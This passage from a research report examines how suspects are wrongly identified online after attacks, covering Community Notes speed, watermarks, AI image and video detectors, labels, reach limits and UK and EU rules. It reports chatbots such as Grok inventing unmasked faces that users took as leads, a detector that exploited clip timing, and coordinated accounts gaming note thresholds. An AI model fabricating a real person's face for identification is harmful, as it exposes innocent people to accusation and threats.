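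Miller and colleagues write that notes written earlier reach helpful status sooner, but they do not report how long notes now take to appear on posts. They report only when AI writers can start on a post. The median post was 185 minutes old when it entered the broadest feed available to AI writers, and a tenth of posts entered within nine minutes. Adding the older median of 6.2 hours for a successful note to be rated helpful gives a total of about nine hours instead of 15. This is a crude estimate, because most posts in that feed never receive a note and the rating times predate AI writers.

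Notes that are written faster still need about ten ratings. In June 2026, 54% of the notes still waiting for a verdict had fewer than ten. Miller and colleagues also found that human writers often do well on topics that change quickly or require a subtle understanding of the situation, and both are true of the hours after an attack. Among posts with a displayed note, 30% had no AI-proposed note.

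In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note and revises it as contributors send suggestions. A note on a developing story could therefore first say that police have named nobody and later give the suspect's name. However, *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes by AI alone and 9.0% of notes by people alone. Collaborative notes also took longer to reach a verdict.

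Revision improved the notes, so the shortage of raters looks like the main problem. The median collaborative note had five raters, compared with 23 for a human note. The system treats every accepted revision as a new note, and only 41% of people who rated a first version also rated the second. Collaborative notes also tended to cover posts that nobody else had written about, which may have been harder cases.

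### Displaying notes on less evidence

The other way to save time is to require less from raters. Laprevotte proposes displaying a note as soon as its ratings are at least as strong as those of five notes that X has already published. The comparison uses eight measures, including the amount of support and opposition from each side of the opinion scale. The note must also still qualify with one strongly negative rating added.

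Laprevotte replayed the 857,256 recent notes under this rule. It would have displayed 35,945 notes that X did not. Among raters whom X had picked at random, 85.8% of ratings for these notes were positive, compared with 86.5% for notes that only X's system displayed. For notes that both systems displayed, the new rule was 0.9 hours faster at the median. The average gain was 9.3 hours because some notes avoided very long waits.

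Looser rules can also make it easier for coordinated accounts to get notes displayed. In Laprevotte's simulations, adding the new rule to X's system made good notes harder to suppress, cutting the share of targeted notes that a single established account could block from 24.4% to 5.6%. But five accounts working together could get 17.7% of their chosen notes displayed, up from 4.0%. After a violent attack, such a group could put a false name directly under a popular post, with the apparent backing of people who usually disagree. The requirement that slows down corrections also keeps out some false ones, so the best threshold depends partly on how much organized abuse X expects.

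### What corrected users do next

A note might also make the corrected user more careful in later posts. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, using 19,854 accounts whose posts had received proposed notes between October 2022 and June 2024. They compared posts with displayed notes to similar posts whose notes never appeared, and counted what the accounts posted in the four weeks before and after.

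Being corrected did not measurably change how much people posted (estimated change −0.1%, 95% confidence interval −2.7% to 2.6%). The researchers also used an AI model to classify posts as misleading or not, and found no significant change in the number or share of misleading posts.

The quarter of accounts that had posted the most misleading material beforehand responded differently, publishing 10.2% more posts after their first correction. Their misleading posts rose by 8.3%, but that increase was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons they had made. These users may have felt attacked and become defiant, but the data cannot show why they posted more or whether they noticed the note.

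The study could not include accounts that had since been suspended, deleted or made private, and it was not a randomized experiment. Its main finding is still plausible for the anonymous "breaking news" accounts that name suspects after every attack, because a note on one post does not remove the attention that gives them a reason to post again. Borenstein and colleagues cite a study in which users gained followers and engagement after a note appeared on one of their posts.

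A displayed note seems to make a post's author more likely to delete it. Miller and colleagues cite research showing that a note roughly doubled the odds of deletion. For the person in the picture, this may be a note's most useful effect, since the average noted post otherwise stays up and keeps nearly 95% of its audience.

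## Marking, detecting and labelling AI images

A Community Note appears only after someone notices that a picture is misleading and enough raters agree. If AI tools put a hidden mark in every picture they made, a platform could recognize those pictures at upload, hours before any note appeared.

A chatbot can generate a face like the one people mistook for the agent who killed Renee Good. A user then posts a screenshot of it on X, and others copy it to Instagram or TikTok. A label can help only if the mark identifying the image as AI-generated survives the copying, the platform checks for it, and readers understand the label.

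### What AI tools put in the file

The simplest mark is ordinary metadata, text stored alongside the picture, such as the name of the program that made it. Anyone can edit or delete it. C2PA metadata, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is much harder to forge. The tool that makes or edits the picture records what it did and signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. Software can then check the signature to see whether anybody has changed the file since. The same system can show that a photograph came from a camera.

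An invisible watermark is embedded in an image's pixels, so it can remain in a copy that has lost its metadata. Google's SynthID, for example, changes the pixels in a pattern that is too faint for people to see but that a matching detector can recognize.

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, tested which tools apply these marks and which platforms act on them. On September 21, 2026, they asked ten popular AI tools for a realistic image and video of a person walking down the street. Some tools made only one of the two, so there were 17 files, eight of them videos. The researchers uploaded every file to Instagram, TikTok and X, and the videos to YouTube as well, then checked for AI labels a day later. The table shows their combined results for each tool.

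| Tool | Marks that software can read | Uploads labeled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Metadata, C2PA, SynthID | 7 of 7 |
| Grok | Metadata, C2PA | 6 of 7 |
| HappyHorse | Metadata | 3 of 4 |
| CapCut | Metadata, C2PA | 5 of 7 |
| Meta AI | Metadata | 2 of 3 |
| Runway | Metadata, C2PA, SynthID | 2 of 3 |
| Adobe | Metadata, C2PA | 4 of 7 |
| OpenAI | Metadata, C2PA, SynthID | 4 of 7 |
| Luma | None | 2 of 7 |
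| Kling AI | Metadata | 1 of 7 |

The four platforms labeled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. Instagram labeled 14 of 17, YouTube 5 of 8, TikTok 10 of 17 and X 7 of 17. X labeled every file from Grok, Gemini, OpenAI and Runway and none from the other six tools. TikTok says it reads C2PA metadata, but it labeled neither OpenAI file, and both contained that metadata.

These results are better than in an earlier 2026 test by Indicator, which Rijsbosch and colleagues cite, where Instagram labeled only 14% of uploads. But the newer test was small, used a single account and did not measure how quickly the labels appeared, because the researchers checked only once. After an attack, a label that takes most of a day to appear would be little faster than a Community Note.

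Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to put machine-readable marks in what their systems generate, though systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply. That later deadline fell after the test, so some gaps may have closed. The Act also requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them visibly, but it exempts individuals acting in a non-professional capacity. That exemption probably covers most people who ask a chatbot to unmask a suspect.

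Companies can mark only images their own systems produce. Wu and colleagues list Alibaba's Qwen-Image 2.1 among the models that people can run on their own machines, where no company can ensure that images are marked.

### What survives reposting

A screenshot creates a new file, so the original's metadata is lost, including any C2PA record. Converting or uploading an image can also remove its metadata. Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own posts where the platforms allowed it and found that most of the original marks were gone. The remaining marks were those that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still read.

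Grok produced most of the invented faces in the Kirk and Good cases. The researchers found metadata and C2PA in its files but no SynthID watermark. X labelled Grok's files when the researchers uploaded them directly. But if somebody saved one of those pictures from X and posted it on Instagram, it would probably have no mark left for Instagram to detect.

Watermarks in the pixels last longer, and fact-checkers have used them to expose false portraits of the police officers killed near Middlesbrough and a false image of a gun in Alex Pretti's hand. In July 2026, Google's detector also helped debunk a hoax photograph of a hospitalized senator, according to Wu and colleagues. In each case, someone had to suspect the picture and then check it.

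Watermarks can also be removed. Wu and colleagues cite MarkNull, a method presented at a security conference in August 2026, which strips watermarks by making small changes that keep the picture realistic. Most people who repost a suspect's face have no reason to do this, but a hoaxer might.

Finding a mark is therefore strong evidence that an image is AI-generated, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that it is not. An unmarked image may come from a camera or a generator that adds no marks, or it may be a copy that lost the original's mark.

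### Detectors on pictures from X

If a picture has no mark, a platform can still try to judge it from its appearance. Detectors are models trained on real and generated pictures to tell them apart, and some look for tiny irregularities that generators leave in the pixels. People can also ask a general AI model that interprets images whether a picture is real, but chatbots often got this wrong when journalists tried it.

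Chrysidis and colleagues tested three specialized detectors and three general models on about 21,700 images from their CONVEX dataset. Half were AI-generated and half were miscaptioned real photographs, and both halves had the same mix of years.

| System | AI images caught | Real images wrongly flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPAI (specialized) | 41% | 25% | 58% |
| RINE (specialized) | 53% | 31% | 61% |
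| BFree (specialized) | 53% | 28% | 62% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 52% | 21% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 | 70% | 31% | 70% |
| GPT-5-mini | 55% | 15% | 70% |

Random guessing would be right half the time. The systems also caught fewer AI images as image generators improved. RINE caught 75% of AI images from the first half of 2023 but only 39% of those from the second half of 2025, and Gemma 3's rate fell from 82% to 62%. The false alarm rate hardly changed, so the newer fakes were harder to spot.

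The test scores the systems against CONVEX's automatic labels, and errors in those labels make the systems look somewhat worse than they are. Gemma 3 may have had an advantage because it helped produce the labels. The test also leaves out fakes that nobody challenged with a note.

Writers of Community Notes also rely on such tools. Chrysidis and colleagues found that the notes often link to Grok's replies as evidence that a picture is fake. In their test, a newer Grok model missed almost half the fakes and flagged about a fifth of the real photographs as fake.

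### Detectors on crisis video

*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces RA-Bench, a benchmark built from 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters, accidents and other public events. Nine video generators produced 16,056 fake continuations from the first frame and a written description of each clip. This imitates someone who takes a genuine picture of an emergency and uses AI to invent what happened next.

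Seven specialized detectors did little better than chance on RA-Bench. Their scores are AUCs, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real clip, so guessing scores 50%. The detectors averaged 55% for videos from four freely downloadable generators and 49% for videos from five commercial ones, after scoring between 68% and 99% on earlier benchmarks. With the cut-off set so that each detector wrongly flagged 5% of real clips, they caught on average 6.7% of the first group and 4.4% of the second, compared with 5% for flagging clips at random.

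The general models also performed poorly. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on real and fake clips) of about 63%. GPT-5.5 labelled almost everything real and detected at most about 4% of the fakes.

Skyra, a model trained specifically to recognize AI video, at first looked better, with one version reaching a balanced accuracy of 68.5%. But it relied partly on the times attached to the frames. When Liang and colleagues replaced the times with frame numbers and left the pictures unchanged, its balanced accuracy fell to 54.4%. Clips in its training data that ended at exactly five seconds were often fake, and Skyra had apparently learned to use that as a clue.

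Reposting made detection harder still. The researchers took clips of 150 of the events and made changes that videos often undergo online. They recompressed the clips, halved their height and width, cut them to eight frames a second and added a news badge. Models trained to detect AI video caught an average of 46% of the fakes before these changes and 1.4% afterward. Adding only the badge to a recompressed clip cut the figure from 30% to 14%. Accounts that make their posts look like breaking news may therefore get fakes past detection software as well as people.

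People did better than the software but were still unreliable. Twenty reviewers correctly identified 60% of the fake clips as AI-generated, but only 41% of those from Seedance 2.0, the most convincing generator. They also mistook real clips for generated ones 23% of the time. The clips had no sound or captions, which can help people judge videos on social media, though captions can also mislead them.

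### What a false alarm costs

A detector can do more harm by flagging a real image as fake than by missing a fake, because it can discredit the best evidence available, such as the bystanders' videos of Pretti's death. Missing a fake leaves people roughly as well informed as they would be without the detector.

Even a detector with a fairly low false alarm rate can be wrong about half the time when it says "fake". The reason is that real pictures are more common. Let s be the share of pictures that are AI-generated, h the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of real pictures that it wrongly flags. The proportion of its warnings that are correct is:

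s × h ÷ (s × h + (1 − s) × f)

AI images made up half of the CONVEX test, and about 79% of GPT-5-mini's warnings were correct. In the full dataset, miscaptioned images outnumber AI images by nearly four to one. If we count just those two categories, AI images make up about 21%, and only about 50% of GPT-5-mini's warnings would be correct. For Gemma 3 it would be 38%, so most of its warnings would be about real photographs.

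Anyone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph can also keep trying detectors until one flags it as AI-generated. If the six systems made their mistakes independently, at least one would flag about 83% of real photographs. The true figure is lower because detectors tend to misclassify the same pictures, but the tactic would still often work.

Since May 2026, YouTube has automatically labeled videos that its own system judges to be AI-generated. Rijsbosch and colleagues report that creators can remove these labels, but not labels based on more reliable signals. This lets a witness remove a wrong label from a real video, but the maker of a fake can remove a correct one just as easily.

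### Why partly altered photographs are harder

All these tests classify a picture as either real or AI-generated, but many of the pictures that lead to misidentification combine real and generated parts. When a chatbot removes a man's mask in a photograph, the street, the car and his jacket may be exactly as the camera recorded them, and only the lower half of his face is invented.

If a photograph is 1,000 pixels wide and 1,000 high, an AI-generated area measuring 100 by 100 makes up 1% of it. A detector that scores the picture as a whole then has 99 times as much genuine material as generated material to judge from. Much software also shrinks pictures to a standard size before analysis, which may blur away traces the generator left in that small area.

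RA-Bench offers some indirect evidence that fakes are harder to detect when the generator uses more real material. Liang and colleagues had one generator make videos from the same 1,830 descriptions in three ways. Models trained to detect AI video caught 70.5% of the videos made from text alone, 42.7% of those that also used a real first frame, and 28.3% of those that used real first and last frames. The seven specialized detectors didn't follow this pattern. Their average AUC was 33% for videos made from text alone, which means they usually rated the fakes as more authentic than the real clips even before real frames were added. The benchmark also did not test photographs with one altered area, which differ from videos that continue from a photograph.

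Chrysidis and colleagues excluded edited pictures from their detector test, so their accuracy figures don't apply to images such as a suspect's photograph with a redrawn jaw.

Defining which altered pictures need a label is also hard. European Commission guidelines from July 2026, summarized by Rijsbosch and colleagues, exclude standard edits such as cropping, color correction and rescaling from labelling but include changes to a face. AI enhancement can fall into either group, because a user may want only a technical correction but get a different face, as with Grok's version of the FBI's picture. The researchers found it especially hard to agree on mixed material, even with detailed written rules.

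A C2PA record can list each edit to a picture, but a screenshot does not keep the record. A watermark can show that an AI tool processed the picture, but may not show which part the tool invented. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) describes an experimental system in which the person posting marks the altered area and explains why they changed it. Viewers can choose to blur that area. In a study with 15 creators and 15 viewers, viewers used this information to judge how far to trust a post and became more aware of partial edits. The system would suit pictures in which AI has invented the face behind a mask, but it depends on the honesty of the person posting.

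### How many fakes get a label

To find out how often platforms label fakes, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August 2026. They searched for words such as "war", "flood" and "trump", along with some about AI, and examined 500 of the posts by eye. Of the 400 found with the words unrelated to AI, 43 were deepfakes, in the broad sense of realistic generated or altered pictures that could pass as authentic. Only 14 of the 43 (33%) had a platform label. Among all the deepfakes in the sample with available view counts, the median was 160,000 views.

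The true share of labeled fakes may be lower, because the researchers counted a post as AI-generated only if they could see clear signs. Five posts that they had judged real or unclear had a platform label. The sample is too small to compare platforms, and the search terms covered much more than attacks. Still, these pictures came from people posting online, and the platforms labeled a much smaller proportion of them than of the fresh files in the upload test. One likely reason is that some of the pictures had lost their marks.

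Even when there is a label, users may not see it. TikTok and X put theirs in plain view, but YouTube and Instagram show some only in the post's description, one or two clicks away.

### Do labels change what people believe?

A label that reads "AI-Generated" makes people slightly less likely to believe a false claim. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) asked 1,354 people from the United States and the EU whether the claims in social media posts were true. The posts paired true and false claims with either AI-generated or human-made images. One group saw no labels, another saw labels on all the AI images, and a third saw labelling with some mistakes.

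People correctly judged false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the image was labelled and 82.1% when it wasn't. But seeing labels on some posts made people more likely to believe false claims with unlabelled, human-made pictures, and less likely to believe true claims with AI images. In the study's fitted model, correct answers fell by roughly three percentage points for these false claims and five for the true ones. Overall, the labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false.

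The researchers conclude that people took the label as a judgement of whether the claim was true. Earlier work on fact-checking warnings found a similar pattern, the implied truth effect, in which readers assume that a post without a warning has passed a check. People in the third group relied on the labels even though some were wrong.

These effects are small, but they could make misidentification worse, because miscaptioned photographs are much more common than AI images. If the laboratory results carried over to real feeds, the extra belief in miscaptioned photographs would outweigh the reduced belief in AI images, even if platforms labelled every fake. This is a rough extrapolation, because labels may be too rare in a real feed to have the same influence, and people looking for a killer's face have stronger motives than paid participants.

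*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* raises the same two problems: people may confuse where a picture came from with whether the claim made with it is true, and no platform can label everything.

The wording of the label matters too. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared labels that describe how a picture was made with labels that warn of possible harm. According to LeeYouk's summary, both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts, but a label that only mentioned AI had little effect on whether people intended to engage with a post. Harm warnings were better at discouraging people from sharing misinformation. The experiment used only misleading AI images, as Höltervennhoff and colleagues note, so it could not measure side effects on other posts.

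Evidence on how AI labels affect sharing is mixed. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which people engaged less with content labeled as AI. If that holds generally, labels would slow the spread of fakes but also give people a reason not to disclose their use of AI. One creator in LeeYouk's preliminary interviews had used AI to extend magazine pictures without saying so, partly because they worried viewers would assume the whole post was artificial and scroll past. Someone seeking attention for an AI-generated portrait of a suspect has the same incentive.

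### What an AI label can't correct

A "made with AI" label describes only the picture's origin. Like a deepfake warning, it doesn't clear the person shown or correct the name in the caption. The X users who asked Grok to remove the agent's mask already knew that AI had drawn the face, and some treated it as a lead anyway. A label would have helped only people who saw the picture later. A more useful warning would say that the tool invented the lower half of the face and that nobody should use the picture to identify anyone.

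People can also act on a false claim even when the AI content is correctly labelled. Wu and colleagues describe a fabricated video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing, China, that carried an AI label. The authorities detained the person who had published it because the emergency claim was still false.

AI labels don't help when a real photograph has a false caption. An X user passed off the Virginia sheriff's photograph as one of the Bend attacker. A perfect detector would have classified it as authentic, and a C2PA record from the camera, if there had been one, would have confirmed this, but neither would have shown that the caption was false.

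## Slowing posts and limiting their reach during a crisis

Community Notes and fact-checks require some research into a post, but a platform can act while nobody knows whether a claim is true. It can ask users to pause before sharing, limit forwarding, stop recommending a post, remove accusations against private people, or stop paying the accounts that publish such accusations. British politicians have argued about these measures since the summer of 2024, when riots followed the spread of a false name.

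### The false name after the Southport stabbings

On July 29, 2024, a 17-year-old attacked a dance class in Southport, in north-west England, killing three girls and injuring ten other people. Within hours, posts claimed that the killer was a Muslim asylum seeker called "Ali Al-Shakati". Police announced the next day that the name was wrong, but the law limited what else they could publish about the attacker. Riots broke out across the country, and many of the rioters targeted mosques and migrants. Jonathan Hall, the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, said that "dangerous fictions" about the killer had helped spark the unrest, according to PoliticsHome.

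According to *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025), a report by British MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, false or unfounded claims about the attacker had received 155 million views on X by August 9. The report also puts the false name's "potential reach" at 1.7 billion people. That figure is the combined follower count of every account or page where the name appeared. It is about 25 times the UK's population, so it is a poor measure of how many people read the name.

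The platforms' own software helped the name spread by showing it to users who hadn't been looking for it. X listed it under "Trending in the UK", and TikTok displayed it among searches that other people had made.

The companies told the MPs how they had responded. TikTok took the name out of its search suggestions on the evening it appeared and out of its search results the next day, and said it would have liked to move faster. Meta removed nearly 39,000 posts for inciting violence, hate speech or supporting hate organizations, and reduced the visibility of posts that fact-checkers had marked as misleading. It did not activate its crisis policy until August 5, a week after the attack. YouTube had removed three channels by August 13. X reported action on "tens of thousands" of items and pointed to Community Notes. Campaigners who checked 1,060 posts from five prominent accounts found a note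 on about one of them, though some may not have needed one.

These totals don't show how much false material stayed up or how many people saw it before it was removed. The MPs concluded that recommendation algorithms "played a key part" in driving the violence. The timing and the trending lists support this, but the companies declined to show how their systems work, and the MPs asked for more research into how far algorithms spread harmful posts.

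### Asking people to pause

When someone is about to share a post, a platform can show a prompt that asks whether it is accurate or makes them wait a few seconds. The designers of these prompts assume that people often share things without thinking. *How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022), a review of such measures, cites Pennycook and Rand's analysis of 20 experiments with 26,863 participants, in which thinking about accuracy changed what people said they would share. Other researchers have contested these results.

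*Battling the Coronavirus 'Infodemic' Among Social Media Users in Kenya and Nigeria* (2022) describes an experiment in which a Facebook Messenger chatbot asked 15,292 people whether they would share various posts about COVID-19. Prompting them to consider accuracy cut intended sharing of misinformation by 4.9%, or 2.3 percentage points, which implies a fall from about 47% to 45%. Warning flags had no effect.

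Even a small reduction in sharing can be useful if it applies from the first share. In Slaughter and colleagues' data, a Community Note that appeared on a post's second day cut its total reposts by a proportion similar to the reduction in the Messenger experiment. The comparison is loose because people in that experiment only reported what they intended to do.

Most people who want to share something do so despite a prompt. *Digital Nudges Using Emotion Regulation to Reduce Online Disinformation Sharing* (2025) looked at participants who had already chosen to share a piece of disinformation. After seeing an existing type of prompt, 77.9% still shared it, compared with 66.3% after prompts that distracted them and 69.8% after prompts that asked them to take another person's perspective. These figures may overstate the prompts' effect. Because the study counted only people who had chosen to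 share, the sharing rate could only fall, and some people might have changed their minds just from being asked twice.

Prompts have a more basic weakness after an attack, because they target people who share posts without thinking about accuracy. Many of the people who retweeted Sunil Tripathi's name believed that the Boston police had announced it, and would probably have said the post was accurate if prompted. A prompt saying that police had not named anybody would give them a fact to check the post against, but these experiments tested more general messages.

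Platforms can also train users in advance. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes a field experiment in which YouTube users watched short videos about manipulation techniques, such as emotional language. The largest average effect was a Cohen's h of 0.13, equivalent to a proportion rising from 50% to about 56%. The researchers used that figure to simulate sharing on Twitter. They assumed that the effect would carry over to another site, last a month and reduce sharing in proportion, so the simulation is not further evidence that the videos work. A post claiming that police have confirmed a name may also use none of those techniques.

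### Forwarding limits on WhatsApp

Forwarding limits have a closer link to violence. In 2018, WhatsApp users in India spread rumors about child abductors, and mobs lynched people. The company then began a test that let users forward a message to 20 chats at once, or five in India, where it also removed the quick-forward button beside pictures and videos (Fortune, 2018). After six months it extended the five-chat limit worldwide, saying the test had "significantly reduced forwarded messages" (Fortune, 2019). In April 2020 it restricted messages that people had already forwarded more than five times to one chat at a time. *Whatsapp sees 70 percent drop in viral forwards after imposing limit* (Udayavani, 2020) reports the company's claim that such messages then fell by 70%.

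The company was counting the same messages it had just made harder to forward, so a large fall was likely. The figure doesn't distinguish false messages from true ones or show whether fewer people were hurt.

Simple arithmetic shows what a limit can achieve. Let n be the number of chats to which each person forwards a message, and q the average number of people in each of those chats who forward it again. Each forwarder then produces this many new ones:

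R = n × q

A message keeps spreading as long as each person who forwards it leads, on average, more than one other person to forward it. If everyone who forwards it sends it to the maximum number of chats, a limit of 20 chats stops it only if, on average, fewer than one person per 20 chats passes it on. A limit of five stops it if fewer than one person per five chats does. With a limit of one, it dies out unless more than one person per chat passes it on. WhatsApp groups could hold 256 people at the time, so an alarming rumor could spread even under a one-chat limit.

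de Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, reached a similar conclusion with a much more detailed simulation. They collected about 784,000 different images from public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia around elections, reconstructed the network connecting the groups, and used a model of epidemics to simulate how a message would travel through it. The limits delayed the spread significantly but did not stop highly viral messages. The type of model they used normally has no stage at which people lose interest, which may partly explain why the messages kept going. The study also left out private chats, where most WhatsApp conversations take place.

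A delay may help more after an attack than during an election, because police often name the real suspect within a few days. After the Southport attack, they said within a day that the name being shared was false. In the Brazilian and Indian groups, about 40% of the shares of images that spread to several groups came more than a day after the image first appeared.

### Holding back recommendations

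On X and TikTok, software chooses much of what people see, so a platform can slow a claim by not recommending it. The number of reposts is roughly the number of people who see a post multiplied by the share who repost it. Prompts reduce the share who repost, and reach limits reduce the number who see the post. The difference matters to someone wrongly accused, because a viewer who never reposts can still send a threat.

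The mildest way to limit reach is to keep a name out of trending lists and search suggestions while leaving every post up. TikTok did this on the day of the Southport attack. X seems to have been slower in a later case. After riots in Epsom and Ewell, near London, an MP told the House of Commons on July 1, 2026 that false information had received over 2 million views and was trending on X two days after the police had corrected it, according to Westminster Brief. X could have relied on the police correction instead of judging an unverified claim itself.

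### Removing accusations and withholding payment

Removing a post stops more people from seeing a false accusation. But the removals Meta described to the MPs were for incitement, hate speech and support for hate organizations, and a post that only gives a wrong name may break none of those rules. Meta has since loosened some of its rules. In January 2025 it announced that it would lift restrictions in the United States on subjects including immigration, so some hostile posts that accompany a false accusation may now stay up.

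Platforms can also withhold payment to reduce the financial motive for posting. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that certain right-wing figures on X drew 38.9 million ad views in the week after the Southport attack, which could have brought in £27,976 a day in advertising revenue. X, Meta and TikTok all denied profiting from the unrest.

X introduced a payment rule on March 3, 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran. Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* reports that creators who post AI-generated videos of armed conflict without disclosing that they used AI lose their share of revenue for 90 days, and permanently if they do it again. 404 Media (2026) pointed out that X would still let them post the videos. A week later, AI videos of captured American soldiers and burning embassies were still circulating,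 according to LexisNexis' *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown*. This doesn't prove the rule failed, because nobody knows how many such videos there would have been without it.

The rule covers very little of what leads to misidentification. It doesn't apply to a shooting, a still picture such as an unmasked face, or a plain-text post like the one that gave a false name in Bend. X could withhold revenue from any post that names a suspect before the police do. That would remove a reason for "breaking news" accounts to guess, but it wouldn't affect the many people who post accusations for free.

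No published study appears to have run a controlled test of any of these measures during an attack. The table shows how close the available evidence comes to such a test.

| Measure | Best available evidence | Use during violence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy prompts | Randomized experiments on what people say they would share | No test found |
| Forwarding limits | WhatsApp's own counts, and a simulation based on election images | Introduced after lynchings, effect on violence not measured |
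| Reduced recommendation | Companies' descriptions of what they did | TikTok and Meta, 2024 riots, no comparison |
| Removing posts | Totals of posts removed | All four large platforms, 2024 riots, no comparison |
| Withholding payment | One report that fakes continued | X, 2026 Iran war, no comparison |

### What British and European rules require

The MPs concluded that Britain's Online Safety Act would have made little difference in 2024 even if it had been fully in force, because misleading claims about the attacker's identity were mostly legal. Police arrested one X user for allegedly spreading false information but did not charge them, for lack of evidence. The committee wanted platforms to automatically reduce the reach of posts that fact-checkers have identified as misinformation, and to take stricter steps in a crisis.

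Ofcom's *Crisis response protocol* (2026), published on June 9, defines a crisis as an extraordinary situation with a serious threat to public safety in the UK, linked to a surge in illegal content or content harmful to children. Large platforms at medium or high risk of such content, and smaller ones at high risk, should have a written plan that lists warning signs, a response team, and the steps the team can take, such as adding moderators or searching for keywords. Each platform decides for itself whether a crisis has begun, and should review its performance once the crisis ends, or after 90 days if it is still going on. Ofcom estimates that preparing the plan would cost a large platform between £4,600 and £10,900.

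Large platforms should also open a direct line to the police, which could be the most useful measure for a misidentified person. Officers could tell X within minutes that a name was wrong. But nothing in the measures would oblige X to act on that information, because Ofcom left out misinformation that isn't illegal, which it considered beyond its powers. The measures would cover threats against the person and harassment, but might not cover the accusation that prompted them.

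The fact-checking charity Full Fact told Ofcom that the underlying law limits what the protocol can achieve. The government laid the changes before Parliament on June 18, according to Digital Policy Alert. Lewis Silkin's *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026) describes how the government had resisted the MPs' wider demands for reform. In July, however, the minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the Commons that misinformation was "very much under consideration".

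European Union law formally goes further. Under Article 36 of the Digital Services Act, the European Commission can require the largest platforms to take special measures in a crisis, such as changing their recommendation and advertising systems. The threat must affect the whole Union or a significant part of it, so a single shooting would rarely qualify. The Act also provides for voluntary crisis protocols with safeguards for free expression, and in November 2025 the Commission announced that it was preparing one for serious incidents. Jahangir (2025) gives election interference and cross-border disinformation campaigns as examples, and says the wider plan relies more on coordination and voluntary steps than on enforcement.

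### Witnesses' warnings are unverified too

The main objection to slowing posts and limiting their reach is that the first true reports of an attack are also unverified. A witness who posts that a man is shooting people outside a station has no more official backing than someone who invents a suspect's name. If a platform holds back every post about the event, people nearby may not get the warning.

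A rule that slowed every unverified claim after an attack could slow more true claims than false ones. Among the rumors that Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues collected and were able to settle, about seven were true for every three that were false, though rumors after an attack may not follow the same pattern. Such a rule would also have slowed the bystanders' videos of Alex Pretti's death, which contradicted the official account.

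A short delay would not separate true claims from false ones either, because false rumors usually took much longer to settle than true ones. If a platform released everything after two hours, most false rumors would go out before anybody had disproved them. If it held each claim until it was settled, half of the true warnings would arrive more than two hours late, when they would be useless.

Ofcom acknowledged a similar risk with removals. A platform that puts speed ahead of accuracy will take down lawful posts, possibly including journalism and political speech. Ofcom judged this proportionate because crises are rare and the danger is serious. That reasoning is stronger for incitement to violence than for ordinary eyewitness accounts.

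### Limiting names instead of the whole event

Much of the objection disappears if the limits apply only to posts that name or picture a private person as the attacker. People escaping a gunman need to know where he is and perhaps what he is wearing, but they rarely need his name. If the police want the public to look for a particular man, they can publish his name or picture, and the platform can exempt it from the limits. Holding back names the police have not published does the public little harm, while a wrong name can lead to threats at an innocent person's home.

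Such posts can also be easy to detect. On the night of the Boston manhunt, tweets accusing Tripathi rose from a few a minute to hundreds a minute in under 20 minutes. Software that watched for a sudden rise in mentions of an unfamiliar name alongside words about the attack would have had a clear signal. For pictures, a platform could use the fingerprinting technique that de Freitas Melo and colleagues used to track images on WhatsApp. The fingerprint stays the same when somebody copies or slightly alters a picture, but a chatbot generates a different face each time, so the platform would need a new fingerprint for every version.

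Limiting posts that name people could also do harm. Tripathi's family was using his name to look for him, so a filter that blocked every post containing it would have hidden their appeals. Such a filter would also hold back posts saying that an accused man is innocent, which would hurt him if the accusation had already spread. Keeping names out of recommendations and trending lists is therefore safer than blocking them, because the family's followers would still see its posts and the accused could still respond.

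The rule would also need an exception for people who act on behalf of the state. The public had good reason to want the name of the masked agent who killed Renee Good. A platform could let through names that come from police, courts or established newsrooms, but those sources make mistakes too. A sheriff's office published Grok's drawing of Kirk's killer, and journalists helped spread Tripathi's name.

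Platforms could test limits on reach without leaving anyone unprotected. After an attack, they could keep every unconfirmed name out of recommendations for a randomly chosen length of time, then compare how many people saw each name and how many threats each named person reported. They would need data from many attacks, because few produce more than a handful of names.

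## What newsrooms and police publish

If platforms exempt newsrooms and police from limits on naming and picturing suspects, a lot depends on what those sources publish. On Saturday, August 1, 2026, a 24-year-old man shot ten people in and around an In-N-Out Burger restaurant in Twin Falls, Idaho, killing three, and then killed himself. That day and the next, the New York Post ran a sharp picture that supposedly showed him holding a weapon. The paper credited it to an X user, whose post called it "enhanced" and drew more than 1.4 million views.

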